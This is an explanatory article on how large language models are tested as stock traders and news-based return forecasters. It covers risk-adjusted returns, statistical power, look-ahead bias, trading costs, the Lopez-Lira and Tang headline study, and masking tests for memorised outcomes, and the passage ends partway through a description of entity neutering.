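# Empirical tests of large language models as stock traders and market forecasters

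## What a test of trading skill has to show

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue any text it is given. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Since 2023, researchers, start-ups and investors have tested whether LLMs can predict stock returns from news or trade at a profit. Published results range from very large profits to no detectable skill, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how people ran the tests.

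Investors want to know whether to let a model manage their money. Researchers who evaluate models want a test whose answers no model can have memorised, such as predicting tomorrow's prices. People who worry about AI systems acting on their own ask whether one could raise money by trading without human help. That possibility has become less remote. By mid-2026, according to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), LLM agents "routinely hold and move real money in public markets".

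An agent that buys an index fund and waits will usually end up with more money than it started with, and so will anyone else with the same capital. All three groups therefore need to find out whether the model adds anything to what the capital would have earned anyway.

### Forecasting and acting

Researchers give models one of two tasks. In the first, forecasting, a researcher shows the model a headline, a company report or a run of past prices and asks for a score. A fixed rule then turns the scores into a portfolio, typically by buying the stocks with the highest scores and selling short those with the lowest (borrowing shares and selling them, to profit if the price falls). The model doesn't decide how much to bet or when to close a position. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*, cite StockGPT, which its developer trained on daily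 stock returns instead of text. A portfolio that bought the top tenth of stocks by StockGPT's forecast return and shorted the bottom tenth showed an average return of 119% a year. Zhang and Zhang warn that many daily strategies of this kind assume a fund could buy and sell thinly traded stocks at the quoted price.

A forecast can be accurate without being profitable. Predicting that tomorrow's closing price will equal today's gives a very small average error, as Zhang and Zhang point out, but nothing to trade on. They also cite an experiment in which a wealth-management firm showed people the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page and let them bet on the direction of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The bets were right 51.5% of the time, but about 45% of the participants lost money and 16% went bust. Those 16% presumably bet too much at a time, since being right slightly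 more than half the time would not by itself empty an account.

The other task, trading, includes the staking. An LLM trading agent is a program that sends market data to an LLM, asks it what to buy and sell, and passes the orders to a broker or a simulator. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) documents every step of such a decision for a benchmark called rta-bench-1, so it is a convenient example.

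Every fifth trading day, after the New York market closes, the program assembles a prompt. The prompt gives the state of the market (the trend of the index, a measure of volatility) and the state of the account (cash, each position, its gain so far and the days held). For each of 56 large US stocks, it also lists the sector, recent returns, some technical indicators and at most three headlines from the last 72 hours. The model replies with a list of orders in JSON, a text format that programs can read. One order might be to buy a certain stock with 10% of the account, with a short reason attached. An empty list means that the agent holds everything. If the program cannot parse the reply, it leaves the portfolio unchanged until the next decision. Otherwise it fills the orders at the next day's opening price, since the closing price in the prompt is no longer available, and deducts a trading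 cost.

The cost has three parts: a flat 5 basis points (0.05%), a tenth of the gap between the close and the next open, and an allowance for market impact, which is how much the order itself moves the price. On a $10,000 order in a stock that opens 1% away from its last close, the first two parts come to $15. Wang sets the impact at the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily trading volume. For a stock with $1 billion of daily turnover and 2% volatility, that adds about 60 cents, but impact can be the largest part of the cost for a large fund or a small company's stock.

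An agent like this affects its return through what it buys, how much it keeps in cash and when it moves between the two. The return alone does not show how much each of these choices contributed.

### Return, beta and alpha

The return is the percentage change in the value of an account over a period. People usually compare it with the return from buy-and-hold, which means buying an index or a fixed set of stocks and not trading again. The comparison is fair only if the account carried about the same risk as the buy-and-hold portfolio, and often it did not.

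Beta measures how much a portfolio moves, on average, when the market moves by one percent. Alpha is the return left over after subtracting what that exposure would have earned:

alpha = return − [T-bill rate + beta × (market return − T-bill rate)]

T-bills, which are short-term US government debt, serve as the risk-free investment. Suppose they return 4%, the market returns 15%, and an agent with a beta of 1.3 returns 20%. The agent beat the market by 5 percentage points, but borrowing a little and holding the index would have returned 4 + 1.3 × (15 − 4) = 18.3%, so the agent's alpha is 1.7 points.

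Caution can be mistaken for skill as easily as boldness can. If the market falls 20% while T-bills return 4%, a portfolio with a beta of 0.5 and no alpha returns 4 + 0.5 × (−24) = −8%. It beats the index by 12 percentage points because it has half the index's exposure to the market.

Researchers often subtract more than the market's share of a return. Small companies, fast-growing companies and recent winners (the "momentum" style) sometimes do better or worse than the rest, and a portfolio that leans toward one of these groups earns that group's return. A portfolio's factor exposure is the part of its behaviour that the market and such styles explain. Wang estimates it by regressing an agent's daily returns on four factors (market, size, growth and momentum) and takes the regression's constant term as alpha. An agent that holds mostly growth stocks can show alpha when the market is the only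 factor and none once growth is added.

The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility (standard deviation) of that return, usually annualised. If the agent in the first example had a volatility of 25% and the market 18%, their Sharpe ratios would be 0.64 and 0.61, so the agent would be only slightly ahead after adjusting for volatility. Drawdown is the fall in a portfolio's value from a peak to the following low. An account that grows from $100,000 to $120,000 and then drops to $90,000 has had a drawdown of 25%.

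All of these figures should be calculated from returns after costs, because small costs add up quickly when an agent trades often. In an example from Zhang and Zhang, a strategy that gains 0.30% every trading day earns about 113% in a year. If poor execution takes away 0.10% a day, it earns about 65%. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a one-year reproduction, on five stocks, of TradingAgents, a system that splits the work among several LLM agents. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after, although the published figures are not enough to recompute either number.

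### Why short tests say little

Returns are noisy, so statisticians use the t-statistic to judge whether an average return stands out from the noise. It is the average divided by its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. By convention, a result is significant when t is above about 2 or below about −2, which chance alone would produce about one time in twenty.

Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Sharpe ratio*, give the link to the Sharpe ratio: t equals the ratio times the square root of the number of observations, provided that the returns are independent of one another. With daily data there are about 252 observations a year, and the annualised ratio is √252 times the daily one. The 252s cancel, which leaves

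t ≈ annualised Sharpe ratio × √(years observed)

So checking the account every hour instead of every day adds observations but almost no information about the average return. Only more years of returns add much, and they do so slowly. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years to reach t = 2, and even then it falls short about half the time. A true ratio of 2, which would be excellent, gives a t of about 0.4 after two weeks, and the measured ratio could land almost anywhere between −8 and 12. Even with ten years of returns on the whole US stock market, from 2011 to 2020, *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* narrows the market's ratio only to between 0.37 and 1.64. The formula also needs a correction when one period's return is correlated with the next, as *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) showed.

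Alpha is no easier to estimate precisely. Using about a year of daily returns, Wang finds a standard error of about 7.2 points a year for a typical agent's alpha, so an alpha would have to exceed roughly 14 points to be statistically significant. With that much noise, it would take about seventy years of returns to establish the 1.7 points in the example above.

Published tests are much shorter than that. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audits 91 papers on LLM trading, 75 of which contain a trading test. Among the 69 that state how long the test ran, the median is 12 months, and 18 ran for six months or less. The papers come from one curated collection, and language models coded them, though a script checked that every supporting quote appeared in the paper. According to Zhang and Zhang, hedge funds commonly want to see a strategy through at least one full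 market cycle, with a rising and a falling phase.

Scoring individual trades partly solves this problem. An active agent makes hundreds of buys and sells in a year, and Wang compares each one with a random stock from the same sector on the same day. This gives far more data points than one yearly return, but trades on the same day share that day's news, so they add less information than the same number of independent trades would.

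### Four ways to look skilled

A good return can come from something other than skill in four main ways, and Wang gives much the same list.

- The model may remember the period. Its training data contains nothing, or almost nothing, from after a date called the training cutoff, and a test on earlier years can reward recall: with no data to go on, one model's guesses about how stocks had moved in 2022 tracked the real moves closely.
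- The program may show the model news too early. Many simulations match headlines to prices by calendar date, which puts an evening headline beside that afternoon's closing price, and this slip alone turned one losing headline rule into a profitable one.
- The account may have held a rising market, or a style that happened to do well.
- The run may have been lucky. LLMs pick their words partly at random, so the same agent can trade the same days differently when only the seed changes (the number that fixes the random choices in a run), and two such runs ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average in Wang's tests.

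Look-ahead bias is a false gain from information that did not exist at the time of the decision. It occurs when a model has the outcome in its training data or receives a headline too early.

Luck can also inflate a result when developers search for the best of many versions, and repeating runs with different seeds does not correct for this. Suppose a developer tests 20 prompts, none of them with any skill, over the same year and publishes the best result. If the 20 results are independent, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 on average. That is close to the median of 2.0 that Zhang found among 13 papers that state a ratio in their abstract or conclusion. Those results may be sound, but a reader cannot tell without knowing how many versions the developers tried. In Zhang's audit, 23 papers report a number of trials, but 13 of those numbers are counts of repeated seeds. Seven more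 papers correct their results for the search. Xu and colleagues found a clear example of the problem in FinMem, an early trading agent whose developers chose the risk setting with the highest return in the test period itself.

### What each kind of test can rule out

A backtest simulates a trading strategy on past market data. The test is out-of-sample for the model if all of that data comes from after the model's training cutoff, so none of it was used to build the model. In a live test, the agent records its decisions before the outcome occurs. It can trade with real money or do paper trading, which uses simulated money at live prices.

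| Test | Memory of the period | News seen too early | Market or style exposure | Luck | Costs and execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest on years before the cutoff | Cannot rule it out | Only with exact publication times | Only with a factor regression | Many years and seeds reduce it | Assumed |
| Backtest after the cutoff | Mostly, if the stated cutoff is right | Only with exact publication times | Only with a factor regression | Several seeds help, but the period is short | Assumed |
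| Paper trading | Yes | Yes | Only with a factor regression | Short, and nobody can repeat it | Assumed |
| Real money | Yes | Yes | Only with a factor regression | Short, and nobody can repeat it | Real, at the size traded |

Researchers who backtest on older years often mask the data, replacing company names, tickers or dates to keep the model from recognising the stock or the period. This helps, but Xu and colleagues note that the remaining context can still reveal the episode. Researchers can also ask the model what it remembers, but failing to recall something in response to one question does not prove that the model lacks the information. A cleaner option is to use a model trained only on text from before the test period. Zhang found that one of 75 papers did this.

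Hindsight can also bias a backtest through the choice of stocks. The developers of FinCon, another trading agent, considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. Nobody could have applied that rule on the first day of trading. Xu and colleagues do not estimate how the rule affected the returns.

Testing a model on data from after its training cutoff removes most of the memory problem, but it relies on the cutoff date the vendor reports. If an agent does well before the cutoff and badly after it, the agent may have lost the benefit of memory or the market may have changed, and the drop in performance alone isn't enough to tell which. The test is also still a simulation of the past, so a search tool or a misdated news file can introduce later information even when the model itself has none.

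A live test closes those routes. Zhang calls it the cleanest control for memory and found it in six of the 75 papers. But a live test can't be repeated. A model released next year can't be tested live on the days used for this year's ranking, whereas a researcher can rerun a backtest with as many seeds as the budget allows. A live test also doesn't remove the effect of market exposure, so an agent that made 20% with real money in a rising market needs the same regression as a simulated one.

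Trading with real money tests execution, which paper trading can only simulate. A simulator has to assume the gap between buying and selling prices, the market impact, the delay, and whether an order would have gone through. Those assumptions are often generous, and 38 of the 75 trading tests in Zhang's audit deduct no costs. A broker's statement shows what actually happened, but only for orders of that size. Trades that made money in a $10,000 account may not do so with $10 million, because market impact grows with the size of the order.

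## Predicting the next day's return from headlines: the Lopez-Lira and Tang study

In April 2023, Lopez-Lira and Tang of the University of Florida published *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, one of the earliest tests of ChatGPT as a stock forecaster. They gave the model headlines about US companies, asked whether each was good or bad for the share price, and compared the answers with what the shares did next. The first version of the paper covered October 2021 to December 2022. The latest of several revisions, from October 2025, runs to May 2024 and relies mainly on GPT-4. In that version, a portfolio built from the model's answers by a fixed rule gains an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs.

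### From headline to portfolio

Lopez-Lira and Tang collected headlines from the web by ticker and matched them to records from the news-data vendor RavenPack, which supply the publication times. They kept only headlines mainly about a single company and dropped those that merely report a share-price move or repeat an event from the previous 90 days. That left 159,137 observations on 4,123 companies. About two-thirds come from press releases. The largest categories are earnings and insider trades (directors and executives buying or selling their own company's shares).

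Lopez-Lira and Tang instruct the model to forget its previous instructions and pretend to be a financial expert. They then ask whether the headline is "good or bad for the stock price" of the named company in the short term. The model must answer YES for good news, NO for bad or UNKNOWN if uncertain, and add one sentence of explanation. They score YES as 1, UNKNOWN as 0 and NO as −1. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to zero so that the answers vary as little as possible.

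In December 2023, for example, a headline reported that the health insurer Cigna had called off its pursuit of its rival Humana and planned a big share buyback. RavenPack's sentiment score for Humana was positive, at 0.65. GPT-4 answered NO, because Humana's shareholders might lose the premium a buyer would have paid.

The trading rule depends on when the headline appeared:

- For a headline published after 4 p.m. or before 9 a.m., the portfolio trades at the next market opening and closes the position at that day's close. About 82% of the headlines fall into this overnight group.
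- For a headline published during trading hours, it trades at that day's close and gets out at the next day's close.

The portfolio buys every stock with a positive score and shorts every stock with a negative one, weighting stocks equally within each side. On an average day, the overnight version holds about 70 stocks long and 20 short. If one side has fewer than two stocks, the portfolio takes only the other side, so it is entirely long or entirely short that day.

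The procedure has changed little since 2023. The early prompt, as CXO Advisory reproduces it, was nearly identical to the later one but left the horizon blank for the researchers to fill in. Lopez-Lira and Tang had added a theoretical model by April 2024. A version from September 2024, with data to the end of 2023, gave an average gain of 0.38% a day and a Sharpe ratio of 3.28. With five more months of data, the ratio fell to 2.97.

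### The jump and the drift

Lopez-Lira and Tang split each stock's move into an initial reaction and a later drift, because someone who reads a headline after the price has jumped can't profit from the jump. For overnight news, the reaction runs from the previous close to the opening price, and the drift runs from the opening price to that day's close.

Stocks whose headlines GPT-4 rated as good opened 1.27% higher on average after the news, and those whose headlines it rated as bad opened 1.79% lower. A hypothetical portfolio that bought the first group and shorted the second before the news came out would have gained on 93% of days, or 89% for news released during trading hours.

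These hit rates are the share of days on which a portfolio made money, so a rate of around 90% does not mean that GPT-4 was right about 90% of headlines. Averaging over many stocks raises the rate. For example, a portfolio of 89 equal positions, each with an independent 57% chance of being right and with gains as large as losses, would make money on about 91% of days. For news during trading hours, the reaction is also measured from the previous day's close, so it includes hours of trading before the headline appeared.

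The reaction shows that GPT-4 sorts good news from bad much as investors do. This is evidence of reading comprehension, but only someone with inside information could have traded on the reaction.

The drift is about a ninth as large. The overnight portfolio gained 0.34% a day between open and close and made money on 58% of days. Its Sharpe ratio of 2.97 over 670 trading days implies a t-statistic of about 4.8, so the gains are unlikely to be luck. Lopez-Lira and Tang regress the returns on Fama and French's five factors (market, size, value, profitability and investment) and find an alpha of 0.33% a day, so market exposure doesn't explain the gains either. The factors explain less than 1% of the portfolio's daily variation.

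The drift continues into a second day, when the portfolio gains another 0.19%, and then stops. RavenPack's sentiment score adds nothing to the drift forecast once the regression includes GPT-4's score. For news released during trading hours, the portfolio gains 0.50% a day, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.63.

Most of this drift comes from headlines about insider transactions and dividends, rather than the news that investors follow most closely. Lopez-Lira and Tang sort 81,700 overnight headlines into topics and multiply each score by the stock's later return. For earnings and revenue announcements, the opening jump in the direction GPT-4 predicted averages 3.4%, with no significant drift afterwards. For insider transactions, the jump averages 0.7% and the drift 0.26%. A typical headline in this group is about a director selling 14,700 shares. When each topic is weighted by its number of headlines,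 insider transactions account for about 58% of the net drift and dividend announcements for another 20%.

### Small companies and bad news

The drift also depends heavily on the size of the company, as the paper's split of the overnight results into thirds shows.

| Company size | Drift after good news | Drift after bad news | Portfolio gain per day | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | +0.06% | −0.70% | 0.73% | 3.09 |
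| Middle third | +0.11% | −0.18% | 0.28% | 2.09 |
| Largest third | +0.05% | +0.06% | 0.00% | 0.06 |

The strategy earned nothing on the largest companies, whose shares fell at the open after bad news and then recovered slightly. When Lopez-Lira and Tang weighted each stock by its market value instead of equally, the Sharpe ratio of the whole overnight portfolio dropped from 2.97 to 0.56, before any costs. The strategy still gained over 300% in total when they excluded shares priced at $5 or less and the very smallest companies, but that filter left many mid-sized companies in the portfolio.

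The short side earned 0.26% a day and the long side 0.08%, and Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that investors are slower to absorb bad news. But the stocks that GPT-4 marked UNKNOWN also fell, by 0.20% between open and close, nearly as much as those with bad news. Among the smallest companies, UNKNOWN stocks fell by 0.48% and bad-news stocks by 0.67%. Small companies in the news tended to fall during the day unless the headline was good, so the short side's profit is not purely a response to bad news. This does not undermine the combined portfolio's gain, because GPT-4's scores did separate the good-news stocks from the rest.

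These findings matter for trading agents tested on well-known shares. In Wang's benchmark of large US stocks, for example, the agents earned as much without headlines as with them.

### What trading costs leave

The overnight portfolio holds about $98 of long positions and $98 of short positions for every $100 of capital, and it replaces nearly all of them every day. Lopez-Lira and Tang measure the turnover at 190% of capital a day. If buying and selling a position again costs c basis points in total, the daily return after costs is

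net return = 33.6 bp − 1.90 × c

Before trading costs, the portfolio returns an average of 33.6 basis points a day. A cost of 5 basis points per trade reduces that to 24.1, and a cost of about 17.7 reduces it to zero. At 10 basis points per trade, trading costs over a year add up to about 48% of the account's capital.

| Cost of buying and selling | Equal weights: gain per day | Sharpe ratio | Weights by market value: gain per day | Sharpe ratio |
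|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bp | 0.336% | 2.97 | 0.054% | 0.56 |
| 5 bp | 0.241% | 2.13 | −0.039% | −0.40 |
| 10 bp | 0.146% | 1.29 | −0.131% | −1.36 |
| 20 bp | −0.045% | −0.39 | −0.317% | −3.27 |

When weighted by market value, the portfolio breaks even at trading costs of about 3 basis points. The profit comes from small companies, which cost the most to trade. Trading large companies is cheaper but doesn't help, because their prices don't drift.

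Trading costs of 5 or 10 basis points may be too low for some trades. Wang's benchmark charges a flat 5 basis points per order, or 10 for buying and selling, before adding anything for market impact. Lopez-Lira and Tang argue that a fixed charge is reasonable because the portfolio trades in the opening and closing auctions, where buyers and sellers get the same price. But a large order in a small company's auction can move that price considerably, and a short seller also has to find shares to borrow in a company that has just announced bad news. Lopez-Lira and Tang say that large or unsophisticated investors would find it hard to keep costs low enough.

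Lopez-Lira and Tang also test a slower version that moves only a quarter of the way to its new target positions each day. Turnover falls to 46%, but the gain falls to 0.085% a day because most of each new signal goes unused. At a trading cost of 10 basis points, the Sharpe ratio is 1.34, against 1.29 for the full version. Even that small improvement is doubtful, because the calculation counts only returns between open and close. A fund could avoid those trades only by holding positions overnight, which would also expose it to overnight gains and losses.

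The portfolio based on news released during trading hours stays profitable at higher trading costs. It breaks even at about 29 basis points when stocks are weighted equally and 11 when they are weighted by market value. However, only 526 days had news for it to trade on, and its returns are more volatile.

### Does a larger model forecast better?

Lopez-Lira and Tang ran the same test on eleven other models and concluded that forecasting ability emerges only in large ones. The overnight results across all stocks fit that conclusion fairly well. GPT-4 has a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 and GPT-3.5 has 1.66, while much older and smaller models (GPT-1, GPT-2 and the basic version of Google's BERT) have negative ratios. Meta's Llama 2 models offer the cleanest comparison because all three sizes share the same design and training data. Their ratios are −0.43 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers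 inside a model), 0.78 with 13 billion and 0.97 with 70 billion.

But the ranking changes when the smallest companies are excluded. BART-Large, a 2019 model with about 400 million parameters, then has a ratio of 3.32, compared with 2.95 for DistilBart, a compressed version of it, and 2.77 for GPT-4. GPT-4's size is not public, but an unconfirmed estimate is more than a trillion parameters. According to a footnote in the paper, the ranking is very similar for small and larger companies, with GPT-4 at the top, but these figures contradict that. GPT-4 has a clear lead only among the smallest companies, where its ratio is 2.38 and the next best is 0.38.

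Some of the weak results also have more to do with following instructions than with understanding news. GPT-1 and GPT-2 can only continue a text, so Lopez-Lira and Tang had them complete a sentence about the share price and counted words such as "soar" and "plummet". The smallest Llama 2 rarely classified a headline as bad. Its "long-short" portfolio therefore held almost nothing short, and the five factors explain 36% of the variation in its returns.

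A cheaper method also comes close to GPT-4. Lopez-Lira and Tang trained a simple statistical classifier on OpenAI's embeddings of the headlines, which are lists of numbers that represent the headlines' meaning. They retrained it every month using the previous six months of returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.53 on overnight news. On news during trading hours, where it had about a quarter as much data, its ratio was 1.71, compared with 2.63 for GPT-4. GPT-4's advantage is partly that it needs no training examples.

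### Why prices might drift

Lopez-Lira and Tang explain why prices take time to reflect public headlines using a model with two kinds of investor. Attentive investors immediately work out most of what the news implies, while inattentive ones grasp only part of it at first and the rest a little later.

Suppose a share trades at $100 and good news arrives. Attentive investors now value it at $104, while inattentive ones value it at only $102. The price settles at an average of the two valuations, weighted by how many investors of each kind there are and how confidently they trade. With equal weights, the price rises to $103. It then drifts to $104 as the inattentive investors absorb the rest of the news.

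Attentive investors can anticipate this, and if the extra dollar were certain, they would keep buying until the price reached $104. In the model, they stop sooner because a third group trades for reasons unrelated to the company's value and may push the price the wrong way in the meantime. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. They are stronger for small companies' stocks, because fewer investors are there to absorb a random order. Short selling is expensive and some funds aren't allowed to do it, so fewer investors correct the price after bad news. The model therefore predicts more drift in small stocks and after bad news, which matches what Lopez-Lira and Tang found, although they developed the model after the first results.

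Lopez-Lira and Tang's theoretical model treats an LLM as another reader of the news, whose accuracy rises with its size and falls with the complexity of the text. If a share trading at $103 is worth $104, an LLM that values it correctly buys it and gains a dollar, but one that values it at $102 sells it short and loses money. They derive from the model a threshold of ability below which an LLM can't trade profitably.

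However, the threshold doesn't fully apply to their experiment, because GPT-4 isn't given the price and doesn't estimate a value. The portfolio buys after any YES, so even a crude model that classifies the news as good would buy at $103 and gain the dollar. That may be why BART-Large does so well among larger companies. GPT-4's Sharpe ratio is also lower on headlines with long words and sentences (1.47) than on simple ones (2.32). On the difficult headlines, BERT-Large, a model from 2018, reaches 1.26.

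### The decline since 2021

The model also implies that if inattentive investors start to use a good LLM, their first valuation moves closer to $104, so the opening jump grows and the drift shrinks. The drift disappears when all of them interpret the news as accurately as the attentive investors do.

The overnight portfolio's Sharpe ratio fell in every period. The standard errors below are approximate and come from the formula that links the ratio to the length of a test.

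| Period | Trading days | Sharpe ratio before costs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 64 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 251 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 250 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 105 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

The fall from 6.54 to 1.22 is between the two shortest periods, whose values are the least certain. The two full years differ by 1.35, which is about one standard error of the difference. A straight line fitted to all four values, weighted by the length of each period, falls by about 1.8 a year, with a t-statistic of about −2.2. A decline is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain.

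Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that wider use of LLMs has made prices more efficient, but the timing fits less well than they say. More than half of the total fall, the drop from 6.54 to 3.68, happened between late 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT until 30 November 2022. Lopez-Lira and Tang cite evidence that hedge funds took up generative AI quickly during 2022, and OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 that March. Even so, it would be surprising if those early users had a larger effect than the many who came later. Monthly visits to ChatGPT rose from about 152 million in November 2022 to over 1.5 billion by the end of 2023.

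Changed market conditions are another possible explanation, as Lopez-Lira and Tang acknowledge. US shares fell for most of 2022 and rose in 2023. The factor regression makes a simple market effect unlikely over the whole sample, but it doesn't rule out that small companies became easier to trade or that investors overreacted less at the open. Chance could also explain much of the very high initial Sharpe ratio. Comparing the opening jump with the drift year by year would help separate these explanations. If faster reading were the cause, the jump should have grown as the drift shrank, but yearly Sharpe ratios don't show whether it did.

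A trader starting in 2024 would have earned much less. If volatility was unchanged, a Sharpe ratio of 1.22 corresponds to a return of about 14 basis points a day, and the break-even cost falls from 17.7 to about 7 basis points. The portfolio for news during trading hours no longer had a significantly positive Sharpe ratio in those five months, even before costs.

### How far the test is out-of-sample

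Lopez-Lira and Tang used a fixed version of GPT-4, gpt-4-0314. According to OpenAI, its training data ends in September 2021, and the headlines start in October 2021. If that cutoff is right, none of the returns were in GPT-4's training data. Llama 2 is an exception among the models because its cutoff is September 2022, so Lopez-Lira and Tang warn that its results may be inflated.

A model's stated cutoff can be wrong, because developers keep adjusting the model after its main training and may use newer text. To check for this, Lopez-Lira and Tang compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. They reason that if GPT-4 had seen later news, its lead should shrink over time as that news became stale. Instead, its lead in predicting the drift rose from about zero in 2021 to 8.9 basis points per headline in 2023, then fell to 3.7 in 2024. The comparison would not detect a leak that helped both models equally. Later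 studies test for memory more directly, by removing company names from headlines and by using statistical tests of what a model recalls.

OpenAI froze gpt-4-0314 on 14 March 2023, so the model can't contain anything from after that day, whatever its stated cutoff. The prompt was public by April 2023, so Lopez-Lira and Tang could not have tuned it to the returns that followed. The results from 2023 and 2024, except for the first weeks of 2023, are therefore the most informative in the paper. Weighted by the length of each period, the Sharpe ratio averages about 2.0 over these 17 months, with a t-statistic of 2.4. If turnover and volatility were the same as in the full sample, a trading cost of 5 basis points would reduce the ratio to about 1.2 and the t-statistic to 1.4, and a cost of 10 basis points would reduce the ratio to about 0.3. The results are decent evidence that GPT-4's assessments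 of headlines predicted returns that were not in its training data, but there is little evidence that anyone could have made money from them after the study came out.

### Front pages and the whole market

In *ChatGPT and DeepSeek*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether news can predict the whole US market instead of single stocks. They had GPT-3.5 classify front-page headlines and alerts in the *Wall Street Journal* from 1996 to 2022 and calculated each month's share of good news. A higher share of good news predicted higher market returns but explained only 1.37% of the variation in the next month's return. The share of bad news did not predict market returns, the reverse of the pattern in single stocks. Chen and colleagues suggest that investors pay closer attention to bad news about the market, so that prices reflect it at once.

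Their paper also reports an "out-of-sample" test for 2006 to 2022, meaning only that each forecast uses a regression fitted to earlier months. The forecasts reduce the squared error by 1.17% compared with predicting the historical average, and an investor who followed them would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51, against 0.30 for the market. However, GPT-3.5 was trained on text up to September 2021, so its training data already covered the financial crisis when it classified headlines from 2008.

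Chen and colleagues give three reasons to think this made no difference:

- The meaning of words changes slowly, and nobody trained GPT-3.5 to predict returns. But a model can pick up what happened after a famous headline without any such training.
- GPT-3.5's lead over BERT, which dates from 2018, did not jump for the years 2018 to 2021, when only GPT-3.5 could have known the outcomes. But GPT-3.5 may also remember the earlier years better than BERT does, which would produce a steady lead too.
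- The forecasts did not get worse after September 2021. This is the right comparison to make, but it covers only 15 months, far too few to detect a change in so weak a signal.

The result for DeepSeek-R1, a more recent Chinese model, is some evidence against memory as the explanation. Chen and colleagues gave it the same headlines and prompts, and its scores had no forecasting power, even though it had also been trained on text written long after most of the headlines. They attribute this to its heavier training in Chinese. The result may equally mean that a signal this weak depends on the model used.

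## Tests of whether models remember the returns they predict

Lopez-Lira and Tang limited the memory problem by using only headlines from after GPT-4's training cutoff, which left them with less than three years of returns. A longer backtest has to include years covered by the model's training data. Several groups have tried to measure how much this inflates the results, and their estimates range from almost nothing to enough to make such backtests worthless.

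### How an outcome gets into a forecast

*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) gives the example of the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow". The headline only gives a date, so it is neutral for the share price. But a model with a 2021 cutoff was also trained on later articles reporting that the earnings were poor. Training strengthens the links between words that occur together, so the combination of Google, earnings and that quarter can make "bad" the most likely answer. In a backtest, the portfolio would then short Google a day before the bad news and record a profit that relied on information not yet available. Checking the headline's publication time wouldn't reveal the problem, because the later information is in the model's parameters.

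A model may also retain nothing about that quarter but answer "good" because it has retained how well Google did in 2019 as a whole. Glasserman and Lin use the term "distraction effect" for this influence of general knowledge about a company on a model's assessment of a headline. Recall of the next day's return can only raise the profit in a backtest, whereas distraction can raise or lower it. Distraction also continues after the training cutoff, since a model will still associate Google with success when given later headlines.

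Some tasks are unaffected by a model's knowledge of later events. To identify them, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. This knowledge would not change a company name copied from an article, but it could change a judgment of the article's sentiment. For example, a 2007 article about the housing market might have seemed optimistic at the time but ominous to anyone who knows about the 2008 crash.

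### Hiding the company's name

Glasserman and Lin gave GPT-3.5 nearly the same prompt that Lopez-Lira and Tang had used and ran each headline twice, once as published and once with the company's name replaced by "Blahblahblah". They also masked products that identify a company, such as Xbox for Microsoft. If the profit from GPT-3.5's predictions came from memory, masking should have reduced it for headlines from before the model's cutoff in September 2021.

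The study used two collections of headlines. One, gathered from the web, covers 6,723 companies with a median market value of $2.6 billion. The other, from the news agency Thomson Reuters, covers 678 members of the S&P 500 with a median market value of $57 billion. The table gives the average daily gain of a long-short portfolio in basis points, before trading costs. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if masking had no effect on average.

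| Headlines | Period | Original | Masked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | January 2015–September 2021 | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Web | October 2021–December 2022 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | January 2015–September 2021 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Thomson Reuters | October 2021–December 2022 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

Before the cutoff, trading on the masked headlines earned more than trading on the originals in both collections. Glasserman and Lin reason that look-ahead bias can only raise the returns from the original headlines, so they conclude that distraction lowered those returns by a larger amount.

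GPT-3.5 rated a headline about Pfizer's plan to buy Allergan for $160 billion as bad for Allergan when the headline included Allergan's name, and as good when the name was removed. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, then fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. If the collapse influenced the negative rating, GPT-3.5 was using knowledge of the future that was misleading for a one-day trade.

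Glasserman and Lin count such cases as distraction, because they reserve "look-ahead bias" for knowledge of what happened immediately after the news. Their result therefore shows only that the combined effects of the company's name, including hindsight, reduced returns. The backtest could still have benefited from hindsight. If memory added 10 basis points a day and distraction took away 13, the masked headlines would earn 3 basis points a day more than the originals, as they did for the S&P 500 companies. If GPT-3.5 recognised some companies despite the masking, the masked portfolio also kept part of the benefit of memory.

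Their explanation for the harm, that GPT-3.5 is overconfident about familiar companies, is also doubtful. In the web collection before the cutoff, GPT-3.5 made a wrong call on 1.70% of headlines when the name was included but gave a neutral answer when it was removed, and the portfolio lost an average of 2.42% on them. But on another 1.69%, it made a correct call with the name and gave a neutral answer without it, and the portfolio gained an average of 2.69%. The results for the Thomson Reuters headlines were similarly balanced. The calls that GPT-3.5 made only when the name was included did not lose money overall, at least when each headline counts equally, so they can't easily explain why the original headlines earned less.

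### Stronger masks and what gets through them

Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic developed a more thorough mask, which they call entity neutering. Mullins described it in the abstract of a talk at the Universidad de Chile. One LLM masks every term that points to the company and then paraphrases the text. A separate LLM then tries to name the company. If it succeeds, the first LLM masks and paraphrases the text again, until the second one fails.

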